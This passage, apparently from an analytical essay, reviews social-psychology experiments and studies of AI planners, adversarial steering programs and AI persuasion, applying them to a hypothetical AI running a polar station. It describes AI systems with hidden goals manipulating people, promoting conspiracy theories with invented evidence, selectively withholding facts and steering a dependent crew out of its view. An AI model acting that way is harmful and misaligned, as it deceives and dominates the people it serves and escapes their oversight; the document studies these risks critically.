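The researchers first announced that the guards could promote one prisoner on the third day. Several prisoners tried to earn the promotion and showed little loyalty to one another. One said he wanted to be a guard "because they get all the luxuries". After the promotion, the researchers announced that there would be no more. The prisoners began to identify with one another and became less willing to obey. The man who had wanted the luxuries threw his lunch plate to the ground and demanded better food, and his cellmates joined in with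 demands they had planned together. The guards couldn't agree on a response, and one of them ended the protest by giving in over a cigarette.

The guards had plenty of power but were uneasy about using it. They offered their leftovers to prisoners and worried about being or seeming authoritarian. They grew tired and blamed one another. On the sixth evening, prisoners broke out of a cell and occupied the guards' quarters, and everyone accepted that the regime was over.

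Most of the men then chose to live as a self-governing commune. They worked harder than before, and some former enemies became friends. But several leaders of the revolt felt sidelined and started breaking the new rules, which the commune had no way to enforce. Then breakfast happened to be very poor, and the men took this as a sign that the researchers disapproved of the commune. Its supporters lost heart. Four men proposed a new and harsher system with themselves as guards. The commune's supporters didn't endorse it, but their scores on a test of authoritarianism had risen and they put up little resistance. The researchers ended the study on the eighth day.

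Reicher and Haslam explain these events through group identity. They argue that people act out a role only if they come to see it as part of who they are, which the prisoners did and the guards didn't. In their view, groups that work well protect their members against tyranny, and people become more willing to accept a strong ruler when their own group fails. The breakfast also suggests that an allocation can strongly affect a dependent group even when nobody intends it to mean anything. A station AI that served bad porridge the morning after a crew meeting could accidentally discourage the organisers.

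Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, challenged the scientific legitimacy of a study made for television. The guards may well have been mild because they expected millions of viewers. Reicher and Haslam answer that the cameras can't explain the changes in behaviour because they were there throughout. This is a fair answer about the revolt, but it doesn't rule out that being watched made the guards hesitant from the start. The study also ran only once. The prisoners might have united by the fourth day even if promotion had stayed possible, and the researchers accept that different men might have produced quite different results.

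### Rivalry and cooperation at a summer camp

Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, tried to create hostility between groups and then remove it. In 1954 his team took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys didn't know they were in an experiment. The staff split them into two groups and kept the groups apart until each had formed its own habits and loyalties. The staff then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys exchanged insults, burned a flag and raided cabins.

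Shared meals and films didn't end the hostility between the groups. It eased after the staff arranged problems the boys had to solve together, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start.

Critics have since pointed out that the result depended heavily on staging. In a similar experiment in New York State the year before, Sherif let the boys make friends before dividing them. The staff secretly interfered with the boys' belongings to start quarrels, but the boys stayed on good terms and began to suspect the adults, and Sherif abandoned the attempt. The early friendships are a plausible reason why the boys talked to one another before retaliating, but the two camps differed in many ways, so the friendships may not explain the different outcome.

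An AI that arranged the work rota could set groups against each other or bring them together, as Sherif did. It could reward the French for beating the Italians, or give both a pump to repair together. Sherif's staff staged the water failure that his groups worked together to fix. A crew who learned that their AI had broken the pump to make them friends would have reason to object, even if they had become friends.

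### How control worked and how people resisted

Graded privileges seem to work best while people think they can advance on their own. The prisoners in the BBC study competed for promotion until the researchers ruled it out. An AI could easily avoid that mistake by always offering the prospect of another promotion, so that each resident had something to lose by siding with the others. The evidence for this effect comes from a single change in one study, although it fits earlier research on when members of low-status groups act together.

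Isolation cuts people off from outside information and from one another. The captors in Korea gained cooperation by weakening ties among prisoners. The BBC prisoners shared cells and could plan a protest without the guards hearing. A station crew would need somewhere to talk where the AI couldn't hear them.

New ideas can also help. The researchers chose the late arrival in the BBC prison because he was an experienced trade union official. He soon suggested that guards and prisoners complain together to the researchers about the heat, and one guard agreed immediately. He also set up a forum where the two groups could negotiate. After the researchers withdrew him, both groups became less confident that they could solve problems. No newcomer can reach the station before November, so the crew would have to come up with such ideas themselves.

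### Why an AI would differ from a guard

Human staff have weaknesses that limit their power. The BBC guards got tired, disagreed and felt ashamed of eating better than the prisoners. At Stanford, a reluctant guard could refuse to be tough and another could go home. An AI that runs the heating directly needs no guards and can apply the same policy at any hour. It might also have no shame for the crew to appeal to. But its consistency could protect people too, since an AI that reliably refused to punish anyone wouldn't give in after a bad week.

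An AI that controls a group's surroundings may be more like the researchers than the guards. In all three experiments, the researchers had more control over the surroundings than any participant. They decided who belonged to which group, what people could win and when the rules changed. The BBC prisoners who fought the guards remained deferential to the researchers, and the boys at Robbers Cave fought one another rather than the adults who had organised the contest. An AI that works through schedules and supplies could be just as hard to blame. The boys in New York State show that people can sometimes recognise who is arranging their rivalry, but those boys had friends in the other group to ask.

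These studies are also small and old, and nearly all the participants in the experiments were men or boys. The volunteers at Stanford and in the BBC prison knew they were in a study that would end within a couple of weeks. The prisoners in China faced real confinement, but most of the Westerners among them were hostile to their captors' politics from the start. A crew might begin by liking and trusting their AI, which could make them easier to persuade. The thought-reform studies offer little evidence about such people.

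## Experiments in which an AI sets people's contacts and rewards

In the BBC prison study and at Sherif's summer camp, researchers set people's contacts and rewards. Since 2020, several teams have let software set one or the other and watched how groups of strangers behaved. They found that a program can make a group more or less generous by changing which members interact, and that a program dividing up a shared fund can make the fund last longer. The participants relied on the program only for their pay from a short online game.

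### The network cooperation game

In the network cooperation game, each player is linked to some of the others, called neighbours. In every round, the player chooses either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. A cooperator pays 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour receives 10 cents. A defector pays nothing but still collects from any neighbours who cooperate.

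A player with four cooperating neighbours receives 40 cents. She keeps all of it if she defects, but if she cooperates she pays 5 cents per neighbour, 20 cents in total, and is left with 20. Defecting saves her that money whatever the others do, but if everyone in the group defects, nobody earns anything.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played this game online in 64 groups of 16. Players started with a dollar each and had links to four or five others on average. The game lasted 30 rounds, though the players didn't know when it would end. After each round, the software picked about 5 percent of all pairs at random. If a pair was linked, one of the two players could cut the link, and if not, one of them could create a link without the other's agreement. The player who decided knew whether the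 other had just cooperated.

In groups that played with no further interference, the average share of players who cooperated fell from 65.1 percent in the first round to 36.4 percent in the last.

### Bots that offered to change people's links

In other groups, the researchers gave each player one extra neighbour, a bot that followed a few fixed rules. Cooperation still declined when the bots set a good example by cooperating in every round, and also when they copied their neighbour's last move.

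Some bots cooperated in every round and also offered their neighbour a chance to change a link with another person, which the neighbour could ignore. When the bots chose the other person at random, cooperation held steady at about 68 percent. When they offered to cut links with defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. When they offered new links to cooperators, it fell from 69.9 to 31.7 percent. Each version had only eight groups, and the starting rates differed by chance, but the rise and the fall were large compared with the variation between groups.

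The bots did so much damage by introducing everyone, including defectors, to cooperators. Defectors could then link to cooperators and benefit from their payments without contributing. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours gains 20 cents a round. If four defectors also link to her, she pays 40 cents, receives 40 and gains nothing. Shirado and Christakis also found that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had many neighbours. Gaining a defecting neighbour makes both conditions worse, and losing one improves both.

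The bots that offered to cut links therefore worked by helping people ostracise defectors. Players in groups with these bots had fewer links at first, but by the last round they had about as many as players in groups without bots. By then, cooperators had formed clusters and were earning more than defectors, and some people who had exploited others at first had started to cooperate.

The effect didn't depend on secrecy. Most players didn't know there were bots in the game, but the researchers told eight groups which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The bots in these groups offered to cut links with defectors, and cooperation still improved. These players could probably guess the purpose of the offers too, since every offer concerned someone who had just defected.

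In a second experiment, a single bot with five links improved cooperation in groups of 16. It dropped neighbours who defected and linked to cooperators instead. If a cooperating neighbour had links to defectors, the bot suggested cutting one of those links. If all of that neighbour's contacts cooperated, the bot offered an introduction to another cooperator. These introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's actions. Introductions had worked badly when bots offered them to everyone from the start, but this bot offered them only to cooperators who had no defecting neighbours. It also moved to the edge of the network in later rounds, so someone looking for the source of the change among the best-connected members would have missed it.

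### A planner that learned its own policy

In these experiments, a social planner is a program that arranges a group's resources or contacts, or recommends how to arrange them. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes one that learned its policy by trial and error. The planner could see the whole network and everyone's last choice. After each round it recommended links to make or cut, which players accepted or rejected.

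Training the planner on real people would have taken far too long, so the researchers built simulated players and fitted their behaviour to data from human groups. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, the number and share of them that cooperated, and a disposition that varied from player to player. The planner trained for up to 50 million simulated rounds. Its reward depended on how much money the players accumulated and the quality of its recommendations.

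The researchers then tested it on real people, with a main comparison of 768 people in 48 groups of 16 who played for 15 rounds. About 69.5 percent cooperated at the start. By the end, 42.8 percent cooperated in groups whose links never changed, 57.0 percent in groups that received random recommendations, and 77.7 percent in groups under the learned planner.

In some groups, the researchers tried a fixed rule based on the earlier bots. It separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to one another. Cooperation in these groups ended at 61.2 percent, so the rule slowed the decline but didn't produce the rise that Shirado and Christakis had found. This game was half as long as theirs and had no bots that always cooperated, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the success of ostracism depends on details of the game.

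The learned planner based its recommendations for each pair of players on what both had just done. The table shows how often it recommended a change when it could.

| Pair | Recommended a new link | Recommended cutting an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

The figures for mixed pairs are averages over the whole game, during which the planner shifted from giving defectors a chance towards protecting cooperators. In the first four rounds, it sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations per round to link with cooperators. In the last four, it sent 0.9 and was much more likely to recommend cutting mixed links.

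This policy produced a hierarchy in each network, with a densely linked core surrounded by a periphery of people with few links. Cooperators made up 96.7 percent of the core, and defectors made up 61.2 percent of the periphery. People in the core had more neighbours, so their choices affected more of the group.

But the people at the centre weren't the richest. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators under the learned planner, and inequality was low overall. Being at the centre also gave players no title or authority over others. In a real group, someone everybody has to deal with would probably gain both, so a station AI that gave its most helpful residents the most contacts might create leaders without appointing any.

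### Why lenience worked the second time

Both the learned planner and the bots that made introductions brought defectors together with cooperators, but cooperation rose under the planner and collapsed under the bots. The planner probably did better because of the other links it changed. It connected cooperators to one another, which gave them enough income to support a few defectors. It also removed links between defectors and many of the links between defectors and cooperators, so each defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

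An invented example shows how this affects people's earnings. A cooperator in the core with nine cooperating and three defecting neighbours receives 90 cents and pays 60, so she gains 30. A defector at the edge whose four neighbours all cooperate gains 40 cents. Cooperating would cost him 20 cents, so money alone can't explain why people in his position started cooperating. But that is only a third of what cooperating costs her, and all his neighbours have been paying for his benefit. McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness and a wish to conform probably play a part.

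They also tested whether this pattern of links was enough to explain the result by writing a simple rule that imitated the planner, using only the players' last choices and the round number. The rule's chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector cut their link rose from 4.8 percent in the first round to 72.2 percent in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule did about as well as the learned planner.

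The pattern of links the planner created matters more than their number. When the researchers tried a planner that created about as many links as the original but ignored how people behaved, cooperation fell. It fell even more steeply under a planner that created as many links as possible. These tests don't show which part of the pattern matters most.

The arrangement may also have affected what players believed. A defector whose few neighbours all cooperate might conclude that nearly everyone does, even if several people elsewhere in the network are defecting. Nobody would have lied to him, but he would be generalising from a sample the planner chose. If he cooperated because of that mistake, the planner would have manipulated him, according to several philosophical accounts. The published results cover players' actions and earnings but not their beliefs about the rest of the group, so this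 effect on beliefs remains a guess.

### A planner that divides a shared fund

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a planner that controlled people's income instead of their contacts. Four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 units. Each round, the planner gives each player some units, and the player decides how many to return. The returned units grow by 40 percent and go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200. If everyone keeps 29 percent of what they receive, the pool can last indefinitely. Any one player can earn more by keeping a larger share, but the pool shrinks if everyone does so.

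The researchers began with a simple allocation rule that mixes equal shares with shares based on what people returned in the previous round:

share = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's return ÷ total returned)

The weight w sets how much of the pool is divided equally and how much in proportion to what each player last returned. Suppose the pool holds 200 units, w is one half, and the four players last returned 40, 30, 20 and 10. Dividing half the pool equally gives each player 25. Dividing the other half in proportion to the returns adds 40, 30, 20 and 10, so the shares are 65, 55, 45 and 35. Fully equal division would give everyone 50, and fully proportional division would give 80, 60, 40 and 20.

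A pool of 200 keeps the arithmetic simple. In the actual game, if the planner had handed out the whole pool, the 100 units that came back would have grown to only 140, and each share would have been 30 percent smaller.

The rule also determines whether a player gains by returning anything. As long as the pool is below its limit, an extra unit returned becomes 1.4 units. Under proportional division, the player who returned it gets all 1.4 units in the next round. Under equal division she gets a quarter of that, or 0.35, and weighting the two rules equally gives her 0.875. Of the three, only proportional division gives her more than she returned by the next round. Its drawback is that a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing afterwards, so she can never return anything again.

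Real players behaved much as this calculation suggests. Koster and colleagues had 40 groups play under each rule for 40 rounds. Under equal division the pool usually collapsed. Under proportional division it survived to the end in 60 percent of games, but never with all four players still taking part, and sometimes one player ended up with everything.

To find a better policy, the researchers used 537 games between people to train neural networks that imitated human players. They trained a planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for the surplus, which is the total amount that players kept over the whole game. With new human players, the planner produced a surplus about 150 percent larger than proportional division, and less inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2, compared with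 just under 0.4 for proportional division.

The planner was less impressive at keeping everyone in the game. All four players were still playing at the end of about 36 percent of its games, compared with 30 percent under the equal-weights rule.

It divided resources fairly equally when the pool was nearly full and more harshly when the pool was low. Players who had returned little typically received nothing for one to five rounds, then a generous offer that seems to have drawn them back in. These short exclusions worked better than the permanent ones that proportional division produced. But an excluded player lost only a little money, while someone denied heating for five nights in an Antarctic winter might die before the generous offer came.

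The researchers also wrote a rule that people could understand. It used the same formula, but set w to (pool ÷ 200)²². When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. About a third of the pool is divided equally when it holds 190 units, and about a tenth when it holds 180. In a second experiment, this rule matched the learned planner's surplus and produced less inequality. The researchers then trained an improved planner, which earned players somewhat more than the simple rule but divided the earnings less equally.

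Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the learned planner, and were more willing to play under it again. This is encouraging for anyone who wants such systems to be open, but the comparison doesn't show why players preferred the simple rule. Players under the simple rule read a description of how it worked, whereas players under the learned planner read only that it aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. They may have preferred the explanation, the more equal division or both.

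A final experiment suggests that the learned planner's success wasn't due to novelty. The same groups played three games in a row. The surplus grew from the first game to the third under the planner but shrank under proportional division, even though the researchers had told the players in those groups what share they could safely keep.

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the idea to networks of overlapping pools. Equal division again led to collapse, proportional division led to high inequality, and a learned planner led to nearly full cooperation. They also derived a simpler rule, based on how many links each member has, that protects the poorly connected from destitution and limits what the best connected can accumulate. But all the players were simulated and followed a standard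 formula for changing strategy, so it isn't clear that people would respond the same way.

### The same method with an adversary's goal

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), a program steers people towards choices that someone else has picked for them. The method closely resembles the one used to build the learned planners. The researchers recorded people playing a game, trained a neural network to imitate them, trained the program to steer the network's choices, and then tried the program on new people. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the researchers who built the planners, describes the program as a product of related methods.

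In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and some choices earned a cent. A program had to get them to prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards mostly went unseen. People chose the target square 70 percent of the time. The feedback was always true, and the program misled people only by choosing when each reward was available.

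Another task required people to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing the order of the signals. The effect is small, but the program could change nothing else and received no information about how each person was responding.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could pass some of them to the program. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the program set how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible for itself. It made high repayments early, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. They trained another version to equalize the two sides' total earnings, and it left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did.

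Changing the goal was therefore enough to turn an exploitative partner into a fair one. Both versions repaid small early investments generously, so a player couldn't have told from those repayments which version she was facing. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust an AI based on how it has treated them so far.

The helpful planners used some of the same tactics as the adversary. When a player strayed from the target square, the adversary briefly made rewards on that square more frequent to bring the player back. Koster and colleagues' planner made generous offers to players returning after being excluded. It would be hard to tell from the rewards and offers alone which system was helping the players.

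The adversary needed an accurate model of the people it was steering. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained a version against a simple learning algorithm and then tested it on their model of human players, the simulated players made the target choice only 58 percent of the time. People whose behaviour doesn't match the adversary's model may be harder to steer. But an AI that had lived with the same sixteen people for months would have plenty of data to correct its model.

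### Goals, disclosure and refusal

In all four experiments with people, the researchers chose the goal. Most players probably wanted to earn money, so a planner that raised everyone's earnings largely served them. But players can still disagree about how to divide a larger total. They preferred the simple allocation rule to the improved planner, although the rule earned them slightly less overall, so maximising the total may not have been quite what they wanted.

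Players can have more say in the planner's goal. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an earlier planner trained to win players' votes. It rewarded people according to how much they contributed relative to what they had, and gave little back to those who contributed a small share. It won more votes than policies human players devised. But the votes followed simple majority rule, which can override a minority with a legitimate complaint. The researchers also still decided who took part and what the planner could do. The review also reports that practitioners don't consider such systems ready for real social policy.

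Shirado and Christakis concealed the bots from most groups, but the effect held when they told groups about them, so anyone using such bots outside an experiment would have little excuse for secrecy. By contrast, the success of the adversary that hid rewards probably depended on players not knowing its tactic, since a player who knew it could have tried the other square at unexpected moments. Dezfouli and colleagues obtained consent online, but don't describe telling players that an adversary was setting the rewards.

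Being able to refuse suggested changes to their links only partly protected players, because a defector couldn't stop a neighbour from accepting a bot's suggestion to drop him. Koster and colleagues' players couldn't refuse an allocation and could only decide how much to return. They could abandon the game, and at least one player dropped out in about 10 percent of games. The researchers excluded those games from the analysis, so the results describe only groups in which everyone stayed. McKee and colleagues suggest that future studies could let people opt out of dealing with the planner altogether.

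Overall, the cooperation experiments seem ethically mild. People agreed to take part, shared at least some of the planner's goal and risked very little. The self-serving partner in the trust game did exploit people, though only for small sums. These results don't show that a planner could acceptably use the same policies on people who needed what it controlled and couldn't leave. Those people would be subject to domination even if the planner's goal were good.

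### What the games leave out

These games are weak evidence about loyalty. The players were anonymous strangers who spent about half an hour together. In the network game, each player had to treat all neighbours alike, so nobody could favour a friend or refuse help only to a rival. Players could keep or cut links, but they knew little about one another beyond who had cooperated. A resident who sides with the cook against the doctor is drawing on months of shared meals and old grievances, and the players had no such history.

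These experiments also provide little evidence about belief. A player who starts to cooperate may have come to trust the group, be copying her neighbours, or feel awkward about taking their money. Her behaviour after the planner stopped making recommendations would depend on which of these was true, but the planner was present until the end of the game. Shirado and Christakis warn that bots that produce tightly knit groups might also increase groupthink and echo chambers. This seems plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because the players had no opinions to exchange.

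Players in these games also could not talk to one another. A real crew could compare notes about the planner and resist it, as the BBC prisoners did with their guards. The crew could also use conversation to cooperate without a planner. Koster and colleagues note that groups in earlier experiments cooperated better when members could talk or knew who the others were. They deliberately studied groups without these advantages to see what allocation alone could achieve. A planner might add much less to a group whose members could agree on how much each should take.

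## Experiments in which an AI argues with one person

The planners in the cooperation games changed people's behaviour without talking to them. An AI that ran a community could also talk to each member privately, and researchers have tested what such conversations can do. Their results bear on whether a belief changed, whether the person acted on it, and whether the change lasted. An AI can change someone's belief without the person acting on it or the change lasting.

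### How researchers measure persuasion and manipulation

To measure persuasion, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, let them talk to an AI, and ask again. Ratings also change for other reasons, so most studies need a comparison group, and the size of the measured effect depends on what that group did.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with a chat about a neutral topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, because their comparison group read cards that also argued for one side.

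Manipulation is harder to measure, because a change in a person's rating doesn't show what caused it. Researchers therefore examine the AI's instructions, count its pressure tactics, check its facts, or give it a goal that would harm the person. Each method covers only some of what philosophers mean by manipulation.

### How far beliefs moved

Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments on opinions covered ten British policy proposals, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

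The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

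An AI can also strengthen people's belief in false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told an AI to argue either for the theory or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with its safeguards removed. Average belief started at 55 out of 100, then rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

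Large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, a difference that is not visible in the averages. Arguing against the theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7 percent that far. The misleading AI more often persuaded people just that the theory might have some truth to it.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

People often ask an AI for advice rather than an argument. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some participants had a neutral assistant, while others had one that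 the researchers had secretly told to promote one of the harmful options.

In the financial problems, 61.4 percent of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the assistant that had a hidden aim, compared with 28.3 percent with the neutral assistant. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. Many people would therefore have made a worse choice even with the neutral assistant. The shifts include people who moved from one harmful option to another.

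Most people whose assistant had a hidden aim didn't appear to notice it, and about 87 percent of them called the assistant helpful. When the researchers asked for general impressions, 13 percent in the financial group and 8 percent in the emotional group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. More might have mentioned them if asked directly.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested an AI with hidden goals on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third of them read one-sided cards. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. The remaining third talked to the same model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

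The table gives two results as percentages. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the other side. "Committed money" means giving up or staking part of a bonus.

| Topic and result | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
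| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report such results as odds ratios. In the investment task, 327 people switched sides after talking to the AI told to use tactics, and 175 didn't. After reading the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't. Dividing the odds of switching in the first group by the odds in the second gives a ratio of 3.44. The ratio was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

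The AI looks weakest on health partly because the cards were most persuasive there. Among people who didn't start out opposed to the recommended supplement, 59 percent became much more favourable after talking to the AI told to use tactics, compared with 58 percent of those who only read cards. The health cards were written as reviews by ordinary users, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. People also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics.

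Results from India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money on policy and health, but fewer of them became firmer in their views. These comparisons pool people from the different conditions, so we can't tell from them whether the AI itself was more persuasive in one country than another. Still, the differences make it risky to use tests from a single country to predict how a mixed crew would respond.

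### Why more tactics did not mean more influence

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used a second AI to look for eight tactics, including guilt trips, exaggerated dangers, false urgency and attacks on outsiders. The second AI found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when the model had only a hidden goal. The model changed about as many minds in both cases.

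One reason may be that some tactics backfire. People changed their views less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. A simple count of tactics combines both kinds, so their effects can cancel out. But these correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences. The AI may have turned to guilt and fear mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

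Both versions of the AI could also persuade throughout by choosing true facts that favour one side, which none of the eight tactics covers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive each type of human or AI was. The correlation was weaker when only accurate claims were counted. If people respond mainly to the amount of information, a few extra guilt trips may add little.

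Errors in counting may hide some of the connection. The AI judge agreed with experts about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on a set chosen to include difficult examples.

Sabour and colleagues also found that their assistant led people to harmful options about as often without a list of psychological tricks as with one. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough. That conclusion is too strong, because the version without the list was still told to consider the weaknesses that went with each person's personality.

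An inspector at the polar station who counted only threats and guilt trips in the AI's messages could therefore approve a very persuasive system. The inspector would also need to know what the AI was trying to achieve and which facts it had left out.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The share of false claims in the misleading conversations dropped from 22.8 to 5.9 percent.

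Part of the improvement came from the AI failing to promote a theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. This was often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

The station AI did the same when it passed on ten true reports and withheld four. A rule against false statements would therefore reduce this kind of influence but not end it.

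Some developers seem to have built in a similar protection. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

People are poor at protecting themselves from false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the AI had made things up.

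### Whether people acted

The best evidence on whether talking to an AI changes what people do comes from a fundraising experiment in the same series. People talked with an AI or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The money was real, but people could give at most £1, which is much easier to give up than a month's pay.

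Akbulut and colleagues' participants also believed they were risking real money, but the charities, investments and supplements were fictitious. The AI affected these decisions less than it affected beliefs, and the effect on decisions was large enough to rule out chance with confidence only in the investment task. In that task, people staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the result may partly reflect confidence in their own choice rather than obedience to the AI.

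The AI's effects on belief and action differed most clearly in Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which people wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points with any of the models, and even that could have been chance. People may be reluctant to publicly repeat something that could make them look foolish.

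This reluctance could protect a group, because false beliefs spread more slowly when people keep them to themselves. It would protect the group less in a secret ballot. If the AI privately convinced the cook that the old heating system was dangerous, he could vote on that belief without having to defend it to the plumber.

### Whether the change lasted

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fundraising experiment, people made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

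Costello and colleagues tested whether people would give up a new false belief after a correction. Immediately after the misleading conversation in the first experiment, they told participants about the deception and had another copy of the AI rebut the first copy's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the new belief was only minutes old. The experiment can't show how well a correction would work after people had held the belief for a month, or how long the belief would last without one.

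Sabour and colleagues didn't follow up with their participants, and Google DeepMind's published results also stop at the end of the session. The effects on people's choices in these two studies may have lasted, but this is unproven.

### The dispute over effects outside the laboratory

Sceptics argue that these experiments overstate what AI can do in ordinary life. The participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would spend reading a political message from a stranger. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so their results may not apply to people with firm views either way. Sabour and colleagues' participants were choosing for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose by following bad advice.

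Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that across digital media, messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so even a persuasive argument has little effect if few people read it. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation may also respond differently. All the persuaders were strangers, whereas in ordinary life an AI would often compete with friends or doctors whom people already trust.

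Participants might also have changed their ratings to please the researchers, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was still detectable months later or why people gave away real money. The effects would probably be smaller in most cases outside the laboratory, as sceptics say, but these results make it hard to argue that they would disappear. We don't know how much smaller they would be, because these experiments didn't observe people who were free to ignore the AI.

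### When people cannot stop listening or ask anyone else

Several of these objections are weaker at the polar station. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the invented charities. This makes the study less like ordinary life but more like a winter in which one system supplies all the news. The crew also can't ignore the system that issues their rations.

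An AI can also keep returning to a subject. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems don't tire of talking and can contact someone as often as is most effective. This could offset the fading. Suppose each conversation moves the plumber 10 points towards the AI's view, and half of his total shift fades before the next one. He would be 10 points from his original view after the first conversation, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, levelling off near 20.

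Whether repeated conversations add up like this is an open question, and the plumber might instead grow bored or suspicious. Records of people who have used chatbots for months are more direct evidence on this than experiments with a single conversation. But an AI that knew the date of a vote wouldn't need a lasting effect, because it could have one persuasive conversation with him the evening before.

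Correction would also be harder at the station. The researchers who reversed the false beliefs knew which claims were false and wanted to correct them, but the station's AI might be the only one with the records needed to find its errors.

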